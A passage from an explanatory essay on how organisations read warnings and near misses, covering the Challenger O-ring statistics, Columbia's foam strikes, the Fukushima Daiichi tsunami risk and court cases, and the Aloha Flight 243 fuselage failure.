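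Thiokol also had physical evidence that the O-rings recovered more slowly at lower temperatures. In early 1985 its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August 1985.

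Thiokol had fired three boosters on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without any damage to the O-rings. Anyone arguing for a launch could have cited these tests, though the Commission did not think they represented a flight well, since the motors lay on their sides.

### How much more dangerous was 31°F?

Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how a probability changes with some condition. Here *p* is the chance that a first ring in a field joint suffers damage, and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit:

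ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *t*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1 at any temperature. The data cover the 23 flights with recovered boosters. Each flight had six such rings, and nine of the 138 were damaged. The best-fitting values are *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156, so each degree colder raises the odds of damage by about 12%. At 60°F the formula gives each ring a 14% chance of damage. At 31°F, the temperature of the joint when Challenger launched, it gives 82%, or about five damaged rings out of six.

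For a damaged ring to destroy a shuttle, gas also has to get past it and the second ring, so the three statisticians estimated the chances of those steps. At 31°F, they put the probability of catastrophic failure at 13% or more. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut it to about 2%, which is still a very high risk for a crewed flight.

The prediction's weak point is that it is for 22 degrees below the coldest of the earlier flights, which ranged from 53 to 81°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation" and offer a different model to deal with it. The statistician Michael Lavine had made the objection in 1991, and he and two of the original three discussed it in print in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991). Several curves can fit the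 flights about equally well but diverge at lower temperatures, where there are no flights to choose between them. If we assume only that cold never helps, the damage rate at 31°F was probably no lower than at 53°F, when gas damaged two rings out of six. The true rate could then be anywhere from about a third to 100%.

Lavine's objection makes the 13% figure unreliable, but it does not help the case for launching. Thiokol first recommended staying within the temperatures already flown, which required no extrapolation. The managers who overruled that recommendation relied on a guess about conditions untested in flight. The warning about the cold passes all five tests. Engineers had measured the cold's effect and reported it, people able to stop the launch heard about it the evening before, and the remedy was to wait for a warmer day.

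### What 24 safe flights could prove

Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss give a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/24, or one in eight, on the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 safe flights. The record also couldn't settle the disagreement between engineers and managers, because 24 safe flights in a row were likely under either estimate. The probability was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and 99.98% at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

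The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public during launches, had better evidence. He had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, though Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. Each shuttle had two boosters, so on his figure the risk per flight was again about 1 in 25. A shuttle with that risk would still get through 24 flights 38% of the time. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimates were much closer.

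Feynman also pointed out that a risk far above 1 in 100,000 should produce trouble and near failures within a reasonable number of flights. Both had occurred before Challenger, although no shuttle had been lost.

Feynman found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to fly for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, managers counted only a complete fracture as a failure and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. He observed that this turned a flight safety problem into a maintenance problem.

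### Foam strikes before Columbia

NASA did much the same with foam. The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen at hundreds of degrees below zero, so technicians covered it with insulating foam. Design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because the tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles.

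The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. As safe landings accumulated, managers came to treat foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning something to repair between flights.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near one of the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. The board found that this ramp had shed foam on 7 of the 72 missions with good enough pictures, or about 10%. NASA discovered two of the seven, from 1992 and 1994, only when the board asked it to look through its old images.

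The closest call came in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis. Inspectors counted 707 dents and one missing tile, which happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, told the board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. NASA adopted a better nose-cap material and considered the matter closed.

On 7 October 2002, during a flight of Atlantis, a piece of foam from the bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required managers to fix the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier bipod loss it knew of this way. This time managers only asked for a study of the cause, and the deadline slipped until after the next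 two missions, the second of which was Columbia's. The board suspected that schedule pressure had influenced the decision, since NASA was working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for launching a section of the space station.

At the readiness review for the flight after the October strike, managers argued that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office also put the probability that the ramp would not shed foam again at 99%. The board called this calculation a "sleight-of-hand". It covered only 61 flights, which left out three earlier losses, and it included the right ramp, which had never been seen shedding foam in any imagery. The 99% probably came from counting one loss among the 122 ramps on those flights, which gives 99.2%. The left ramp's actual record gives about 90%.

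Even a correct loss rate would not have shown how often a large piece of foam would do fatal harm, which was the main question. Estimating that risk requires counting losses rather than flights. Managers knew of four bipod losses by then, all harmless. At 95% confidence, four harmless losses are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 53% per loss.

In 1990 a formal risk study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and attributed about 40% of that risk to debris. NASA praised the study, but the board thought the agency had not made full use of it. The study covered the tiles, whereas the fatal strike on Columbia hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

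### Columbia's last flight

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam from the left bipod ramp hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage. One tracking camera had lost the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing.

Engineers at Boeing estimated the size and speed of the foam accurately, then entered them into a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Tests had validated Crater for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. The program predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the small-scale tests.

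For the carbon panels, the engineers used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, that predicted a breach at impact angles above 15 degrees. One possible path had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees, but they reasoned that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. As with the O-rings, they were applying test results to conditions far outside those tested.

The engineers wanted photographs to settle the question. Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with the necessary security clearance, to find out whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing and never received an answer. The program's managers declined to ask for pictures. The board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities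 to discover the damage.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, told a meeting on 21 January that there was "not much we can do about it". She wanted to know whether the argument for flying after the October strike had been sound, because it affected the next launch. She reread the argument that day and called it "lousy" in an email to her boss. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

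Before launch, the foam was a weaker warning than the O-rings. More than a hundred flights had returned with damage that NASA could repair, and engineers had long believed that foam could not harm the carbon panels. After the strike, the warning was much clearer, and asking for photographs would have taken little effort. It is less certain that photographs would have saved the crew, though the board described a rescue and repair plan that might have worked.

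### How people judge a near miss

Experiments suggest that this reading of near misses is common outside NASA too. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) proposed that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk has not changed.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students operated a simulated Mars rover. Each day they used estimates of wheel damage to decide what the rover should do, and their payoffs depended on the results. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices.

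A later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin dealt with floods and hurricanes. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes further work by the three, which found that the effect depended on how people interpreted the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more careful.

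The students in the rover experiment had the failure data, so the near misses gave them no new information and they were wrong to feel safer. NASA, by contrast, did not know the true odds of failure, and a safe landing was some evidence that they were not terrible. But an eroded O-ring was also evidence of a partial failure, and NASA's procedures gave that evidence too little weight. NASA called a problem "in-family" if it had occurred before and engineers believed they understood it. Under that label, each new foam strike looked more familiar than the last and needed less explanation.

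## The tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi

NASA's managers misjudged damage that recurred on flight after flight. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had no such damage to assess at Fukushima Daiichi, its nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The first reactor started up in 1971, and for 40 years no tsunami reached the main buildings. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, caused a tsunami that flooded almost the entire site.

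The earthquake cut every power line to the plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered the cooling. About 45 minutes later the tsunami wrecked the pumps that brought in seawater, and all but one of the generators failed. The fuel melted in all three reactors, and hydrogen explosions tore open reactor buildings. In May 2026 more than 22,600 people were still evacuees, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

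### How TEPCO chose its design wave

Engineers protect a coastal plant by choosing a design wave, the highest tsunami they think it must withstand, and placing vital equipment above it. TEPCO's first design wave was 3.122 m, the local height of a tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, object that giving the height to the nearest millimetre implied an accuracy that is impossible even today. The site was originally a bluff about 30 m high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 m for the main buildings of Units 1 to 4, which brought them closer to bedrock and made it easier to deliver equipment and pump seawater. It put the seawater pumps at 4 m.

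Most published heights for the plant are measured from the Onahama datum, a local reference level 0.74 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. They also mix three measurements. Wave height is the water level at the shoreline. Run-up is the highest level the water reaches on land, which can be well above the wave height. Flow depth is the depth of water above the ground. In 2011 the wave was about 13 m high at the shore, the water reached 14 to 15 m over much of the site, and it was up to 5.5 m deep around buildings on ground at a height of 10 m.

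In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating design waves. Engineers picked the past tsunami that had affected a site most, modeled the earthquake behind it, varied the model's details and kept the highest resulting wave. The method divided the sea off eastern Japan into segments and gave each a maximum earthquake based on a historical event. It put no earthquake source in the deep trench off Fukushima. TEPCO applied the method, with an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5, and raised its design wave to 5.7 m.

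Anything missing from the historical record was therefore also missing from the model, much as American precursor analysts could not score an accident sequence missing from their event trees. Synolakis and Kânoğlu prefer an older principle, which the seismologist Masataka Ando had argued for in Japan. The last big earthquake on a fault zone may not be the largest it can produce, so a planner should assume that the largest known one could happen anywhere along the coast. By their estimate, that would have meant planning for a magnitude of at least 8.2.

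### What 40 quiet years could show

Researchers studying sediment north of the plant concluded that massive tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years. If the chance in any one year is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one in 40 years is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰ = 1 − 0.961 = 0.039

If a wave large enough to destroy a plant comes about once in 1,000 years, the plant has about a 4% chance of being hit in 40 years of operation, and about a 96% chance of a clean record. If the wave comes only once in 10,000 years, the chance of a clean record is 99.6%. As with the shuttle's 24 safe flights, the record is almost equally likely at either rate.

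By the rule of three, 40 years without a flood are compatible with a flood as often as once every 13 years. The plant's six reactors don't provide 240 years of independent evidence, because one wave reaches all of them. Neighbouring plants add little evidence for the same reason, and the 2011 tsunami struck four of them.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that engineers can use a small earthquake to check several of their assumptions about how a site shakes, but they can't use a small tsunami to test a forecast of water pouring over a wall. Sediment is more useful because it holds a record of tsunamis over thousands of years.

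### The warnings in order

In 869, a tsunami now called Jogan flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. A 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis listed it among the strongest in the region and cited 19 studies, the latest from 1969. According to Risk Frontiers' *Ten Years After the 2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake and Tsunami*, researchers found physical evidence of it in 1991. These deposits were a reason for concern, but they did not show how high the water had been at TEPCO's site.

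In December 1999 a storm surge at high tide flooded two reactors at the Le Blayais plant in France and cut off part of their power. The dikes were too low, and rooms with emergency equipment were not properly protected against water. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, French regulators then ordered all 19 nuclear stations to reassess their flood risk and waterproof those rooms. The work took seven years and cost €110 million, or about €5.8 million per station. Japanese industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that the country's safety experts knew about Le Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants. The news therefore reached Japan, whereas Perrow expected news of an accident to get lost between organisations.

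In July 2002 a Japanese government committee of earthquake experts published its Long-Term Assessment. The committee estimated a 20% chance within 30 years of a large "tsunami earthquake", a kind that raises unusually high waves, along the Japan Trench. It said the earthquake could happen anywhere in that zone, including off Fukushima. This contradicted the engineers' method, which was five months old. The following March the committee's parent body rated its confidence in both the location and the probability as rather low.

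In 2006, new safety guidelines required plants to withstand even extremely rare tsunamis, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their plants against them. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to estimate the tsunami that the Long-Term Assessment implied for Fukushima Daiichi. The company took a model of the 1896 earthquake, whose tsunami had killed 22,000 people further north, and moved it to the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO received the results in the spring of 2008. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) gives the figures. In the model, the water reached 15.707 m at the southeast edge of the site but stayed below 10 m on the east side, and it stood about 2.6 m deep beside the Unit 4 reactor building. A second calculation, based on the Jogan tsunami, gave wave heights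 of 8.7 to 9.2 m.

TEPCO looked into countermeasures but decided not to act immediately and instead to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the Long-Term Assessment. That review was expected to last until about 2012. In 2009 the company updated its official tsunami estimate to 6.1 m, using new data on the seabed and tides but still the 2002 method.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, asked a regulatory panel why it had not considered the Jogan tsunami at all. "I find it unacceptable," he told them (Kageyama, 2012, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*). In November 2010 TEPCO engineers told an international symposium that they had confirmed the plant was safe, with a maximum water level of 5.7 m. In February 2011 NISA let Unit 1 run for another ten years without reassessing the tsunami risk.

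On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO met NISA for 30 or 40 minutes and gave it a three-page briefing paper on studies suggesting that a tsunami of about 10 m could hit the plant. The company promised a new assessment by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, said he was seeing the estimates for the first time and told TEPCO to respond quickly if they were true.

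| Height | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3.1 m | Original design wave, from the 1960 tsunami |
| 4 m | Ground under the seawater pumps |
| 5.7 m | Design wave after the 2002 review |
| 6.1 m | Design wave after the 2009 update |
| 8.4 to 10.2 m | 2008 trial with a source based on the Long-Term Assessment, wave height |
| 10 m | Ground under the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 |
| 13.1 m | 2011 tsunami at the shore, estimated afterwards |
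| 15.5 m | 2011 tsunami, highest water level near those buildings (10 m of ground plus 5.5 m of water) |
| 15.7 m | 2008 trial, highest water level at the southeast edge of the site |

The 2008 trial was a less accurate forecast than the last two figures suggest. Its highest water level occurred at one edge of the site, and it predicted a flood around the buildings less than half as deep as the real one. It did correctly show that water could get in.

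### TEPCO's defence and its critics

After the accident, a TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had run the trial "voluntarily by assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". No such tsunami had started in the trench off Fukushima, so there was no accepted model of one. TEPCO had asked the Society of Civil Engineers to revise the models. The company also argued that the 2011 earthquake matched neither the Long-Term Assessment nor Jogan, because it ruptured a much wider area than either.

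The word "voluntarily" is misleading, since the Supreme Court found that TEPCO had commissioned the trial calculation in response to NISA's instruction. The lack of a source model is a better argument, but relying on it means treating a short record as proof that a stretch of fault is safe, which was risky given Japan's records. One list that Acton and Hibbs cite has 12 tsunamis since 1498 that rose above 10 m somewhere in or around Japan, about one every 43 years. Most were nowhere near Fukushima, but they show that waves of this size had occurred repeatedly in the region.

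TEPCO looked for traces of the Jogan tsunami near the plant. By one account it found none, but by another it found deposits north of the plant at heights of up to 4 m and dismissed them. A seismologist on the investigation committee said there was naturally no record of great damage at the site itself, because a high cliff had stood there before TEPCO cut it down.

Acton and Hibbs conclude that the accident was preventable, but they say only that better practice "might" have predicted the tsunami, because warning signs are much easier to spot with hindsight. Even the experts who expected an earthquake off Miyagi, to the north, had predicted a magnitude of about 7.5. Acton and Hibbs are more confident that TEPCO could have moved generators and batteries uphill, sealed the rooms that held them, and protected the seawater pumps or provided another way to remove heat.

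Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that generators placed 6 m higher would probably have survived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This looks too optimistic because the tsunami also flooded the switchboards that would have distributed the power, and Acton and Hibbs point out that the plant could not have got rid of its heat without the seawater pumps. A full remedy would have cost more, though probably not much by the standards of a nuclear plant.

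By a rough calculation, TEPCO needed little confidence in the 2008 trial to justify protecting the plant. Suppose the company gave the Long-Term Assessment only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and thought that only a quarter of the earthquakes it described would threaten this plant. The 20% risk over 30 years then falls to 0.5%. A Tokyo court later put the company's losses at about 13 trillion yen, so the expected loss is about 65 billion yen. The French upgrades cost less than 1 billion yen per station, so even work at twenty times that price would have been worthwhile. Both fractions are invented, and the calculation assumes that the work would have succeeded, but the expected loss is more than three times the cost of that work.

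### Onagawa and the other plants

The Onagawa plant, owned by the Tohoku Electric Power Company, was the closest nuclear plant to the earthquake's epicentre. In 1968 a committee of the company's civil engineers interviewed local people and concluded that the highest likely tsunami there was about 3 m, almost the same as TEPCO's figure. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although it did not know how high they had been locally, and the company built the plant at 14.8 m. Using the same kinds of model as TEPCO, the company raised its estimate to 9.1 m in 1987 and 13.6 m in 2002, but the plant already stood above both heights.

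Synolakis and Kânoğlu list the heights and losses at the four plants that the tsunami reached:

| Plant | Estimate before 2011 | Wave in 2011 | Ground level | Power lines lost | Diesel generators lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10 to 13 m | 6 of 6 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
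| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Their text disagrees with their table about Onagawa, where it implies that only two generators survived. Tokai's heights count from a different local datum.

The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by 1 m, to 13.8 m, so the plant cleared the wave by less than a metre, and some water still got into a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit. Its builders had an advantage in judging the risk, because the great tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 had devastated the coast nearby, whereas people near Fukushima had no such disaster in living memory. Onagawa's success therefore owes something to local history as well as to the good judgment of its engineers, who decided not to rely on a 3 m estimate.

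Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, is better evidence that a warning could lead to action in time. Its owner used a tsunami model from the local prefecture to raise the plant's design wave to 5.7 m, and then built a 6.1 m wall around the seawater pumps. Workers finished the wall two days before the tsunami, but had made only one of the two pump pits watertight. The other pit flooded, and the plant lost one generator. The pumps in the watertight pit stayed dry and kept the other two generators running.

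### The courts

Thousands of evacuees sued both TEPCO and the state. TEPCO has to compensate victims of a nuclear accident whether or not it was at fault, so orders for it to pay are weak evidence of what it could have foreseen. The state's liability depended on whether the industry minister should have ordered protective work. In 2020 the Sendai High Court ruled that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site's ground level, and should have acted by the end of 2006.

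On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan overturned that ruling by three votes to one. It considered whether an order would have prevented the accident, without deciding whether the minister could have foreseen the tsunami. Plants in Japan relied on keeping water off the site, so TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the tsunami in the 2008 trial calculation, mainly on the southeast side. The real earthquake was far larger than the one assumed, and water also came in from the east, so the accident might well have happened anyway.

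The majority called the 2008 trial a reasonable estimate with a proper margin for safety, which is hard to reconcile with TEPCO's description of it. The weaker part of the ruling is the assumption that TEPCO would have built only a wall. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno wrote that before the accident no expert seems to have seriously argued for other protection, such as watertight rooms, in addition to a seawall. But French regulators had ordered both after the flood at Le Blayais, and Tokai's owner was sealing its pump pits. Kanno also found it hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow".

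Lower courts have followed the 2022 ruling. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court cleared the state and ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

The cases against TEPCO's executives depended on whether the tsunami was foreseeable. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a suit brought by shareholders. According to Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found that the four had put off decisions and that protective work could have been finished in about two years. The Tokyo High Court reversed the order on 6 June 2025. According to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), it held that the experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing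 data" that called for immediate action. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* explains that the district court saw the Long-Term Assessment as a credible warning, while the high court saw it as one opinion among many.

Three months earlier, on 5 March 2025, the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) had upheld the acquittal of two former executives on charges of criminal negligence. The prosecution had not shown that a seawall or similar work would have prevented the accident in time, so the question was whether the executives should have shut down the plant. The lower court had reasoned that such a drastic step requires a high degree of foreseeability, since a power company has a legal duty to supply electricity. The Supreme Court agreed that the Long-Term Assessment did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 m, because the assessment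 lacked generally accepted positive evidence, its own publisher had rated its reliability low, and neither nuclear regulators nor local governments had fully adopted it.

These rulings do not settle whether the 2008 trial calculation was a usable warning, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence. Evidence too weak to justify closing a plant may still justify a smaller measure, such as sealing a door. Engineers recorded the result, and it reached managers who could act. It showed water several metres deep around buildings that had their emergency power in the basement, and any engineer could have seen the danger without knowing what happened later. The calculation therefore passes the first four tests. The fifth, whether there was time for a bearable remedy, is less certain. TEPCO had nearly three years, and the District Court estimated that the work would take two. But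 Justice Koichi Kusano, in a separate opinion in the criminal case, thought it inconceivable that the company could have finished the work by March 2011.

Kusano joined the acquittal but thought the prosecution had chosen the wrong charge. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7 m result to the state promptly, but it took more than two years and ten months to do so. Had it reported in 2008, the minister might have ordered protective work. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until the work was complete. All four threatened reactors might then have been shut down when the tsunami came, with much less heat to remove. Kusano acknowledged that the state might not have issued the order promptly. A senior NISA official's account to Acton and Hibbs supports that doubt. The official told them that the agency had neither commissioned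 nor reviewed any simulation of how far a tsunami would run up the site.

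## The fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its roof in flight. Its designers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap and let the air out safely, and their tests had supported this. Experts had not disputed the cabin's safety, as they did the tsunami risk at Fukushima for years before the plant flooded. The sociologist John Downer uses the accident to argue that some disasters have no warning signs that anyone could have recognised beforehand. The investigators' findings support him on the aircraft's design, but much less on the airline's maintenance and the regulator's oversight.

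### What happened

Flight 243 left Hilo, Hawaii, for Honolulu with 95 people on board. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, an 18-foot length of the upper fuselage tore away, leaving first-class passengers strapped into their seats in the open air. The escaping air swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the plane to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui about 12 minutes later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Jetliner's Damage Greater Than Suspected*, seven floor beams had broken and one engine had failed. Joseph Nall, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, told reporters that few aircraft with so much damage had ever landed safely.

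The plane was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, the second-highest total of any 737, according to Hashmi's *Revisiting Aloha Airline Flight 243*. The flights lasted 24 minutes on average. The number of flights matters because each one stretches the cabin slightly as the pressure inside rises above the pressure outside. Repeated stretching causes metal fatigue, in which tiny cracks form and grow under loads that the metal could easily bear once.

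### A skin designed to fail safely

The 737's aluminium skin was 0.036 inches thick. Boeing's engineers assumed it might rupture, so they glued strips called tear straps behind it every 10 inches. They expected a running crack to turn when it reached a strap, so that the skin would fold back in a flap and release the air in a controlled way. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains that the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. The engineers thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade flying through the cabin wall, and they had estimated the size of the hole it would make.

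Boeing tested the idea by driving guillotine blades through pressurised sections of skin, and the skin flapped open as expected. It also pressurised half of a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the planned life of the aircraft, and found no major cracks. Maclin's *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure* describes a Boeing test of the older 707 in which natural fatigue cracks joined up and the skin still flapped safely.

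In the 1980s Boeing drew up extra inspections for ageing aircraft but left out the thin fuselage skin, because it believed a flap would make any serious crack obvious. Other manufacturers included the skin in theirs. Extra inspections of the skin might have caught the cracks.

### How small cracks defeated the flap

Neighbouring skin panels overlapped by about three inches. On the first 291 aircraft, Boeing joined them with glue and three rows of rivets, and relied on the glue to carry the cabin pressure load. The glue came on a cloth tape that workers had to keep at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before use. If the tape was too cold when they applied it, moisture condensed on it, and if it warmed too early, the glue began to set. Either mistake left areas that bonded badly or not at all.

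Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and forced the sheets further apart. As the glue failed, the rivets took over the load. Boeing had cut the rivet holes wider at the top so that the heads would sit flush, but the skin was so thin that the cut went all the way through and left a sharp edge where stress concentrated. Cracks started at one hole after another, a condition engineers call multiple site damage.

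A crack runs easily along a row of damaged holes, like a tear along the perforations in a sheet of stamps, because it has much less metal to break than a crack through sound metal. Many cracks that are hard to see can therefore join very quickly into one more than 40 inches long. The missing roof fell into the sea, so the investigators had to infer the sequence from the rest of the plane and its history. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, they concluded that the failure probably began at a joint on the left side called S-10L, and that cracking, loose tear straps or both had stopped the skin from flapping.

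Boeing later reproduced the effect. It pressurised a 737 panel with a crack at a joint, and the skin flapped safely. When engineers added small saw cuts at the rivet holes of another such joint, the panel failed suddenly once the main crack was about 20 inches long. Maclin thought the amount of added damage was perhaps unrealistic.

### Accidents without a recognisable error

Downer points out that no test can reproduce everything about real use, so engineers must decide which features matter. For the 737 they chose the number of pressurisations. Their test fuselage was new, well glued and in a dry laboratory, whereas Aloha's plane was old, badly glued and based beside a warm sea. Aloha's plane failed after about 60% as many pressurisations as the test fuselage had survived. A longer test might not have helped, because every cycle stretched the same well-made joints.

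Engineers cannot be sure they have chosen the right features for a test, because they choose them using the same theories that the test is supposed to check. Boeing expected the worst rupture to come from an engine blade, so it tested blades, and those tests could not show what a row of cracked rivet holes would do. Until something breaks, engineers cannot tell a false belief with good evidence behind it from a true one. Downer concludes that some accidents do not result from any error that a careful person could have recognised at the time. He calls these epistemic accidents, which he defines as accidents that happen because a technological assumption proves wrong even though there were good reasons to hold it.

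He thinks that epistemic accidents are a minority, and that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organisational failings. Nobody can predict an individual epistemic accident, but they are more likely where a technology goes beyond established theory and experience. Perrow's normal accidents are also unpredictable, but they differ from epistemic accidents in most other ways.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
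|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several trivial faults combine | A well-founded belief is false |
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Probably not in the same way | Probably, until engineers find the cause |
| What engineers learn | Little | A great deal |

Downer cites the Comet, an early British jet airliner, as an example of a repeated accident. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, and another was lost in April, before investigators had found the cause of the first. The second probably failed from the same kind of fatigue. He argues that if Flight 243 had disappeared over the ocean, other 737s would surely have failed the same way.

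The contrast works less well for Three Mile Island, which Downer treats as a normal accident that might never recur in ten thousand years. The exact sequence of events might not recur, but a very similar one had already happened at Davis-Besse. He also counts the DC-10 cargo door failures as epistemic accidents, although the door had blown open twice before the crash near Paris. Readers therefore can't easily tell from his definition alone which accidents are epistemic.

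### What people knew before the accident

Boeing learned of corrosion in the glued joints in 1970. It dropped the design in 1972, but Aloha's plane, the 152nd built, still had the old joints. In 1974 Boeing warned airlines in a service bulletin that prolonged flying with unglued areas would cause fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet found one in service. Aloha told investigators that it had added the bulletin to its maintenance plan. In 1984 Aloha reported the first such crack, and before the accident it found a 7.5-inch crack at the same height on another of its 737s.

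In August 1987, after a foreign airline reported several more cases, Boeing issued an alert calling for inspections of all these joints, including S-10L. The FAA then required inspections only at S-4, a joint nearer the top of the fuselage, although airlines had already found cracks at S-10 and S-14 as well as S-4. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the accident, an FAA employee testified that the agency had considered which joint was most likely to crack and how much work the inspections would take.

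Aloha inspected S-4 on the accident aircraft in November 1987 and repaired two cracked areas. It missed many other cracks that an electrical probe would have detected, and had no record of using one. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the airlines' trade association explains how inspectors could miss cracks. They had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets, usually at night, on scaffolding and sometimes roped to the rafters. The inspector who found the two cracked areas had received two hours of formal training in methods like the probe. Aloha had no engineering department, and its planning staff put the FAA's order in the inspector's mailbox without technical comment.

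Aloha carried out its heaviest checks every 15,000 flying hours, a shorter interval than the 20,000 hours Boeing recommended. But its planes made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed, so they made about one and a half times as many flights between checks as Boeing's schedule implied (2 × 15,000 ÷ 20,000).

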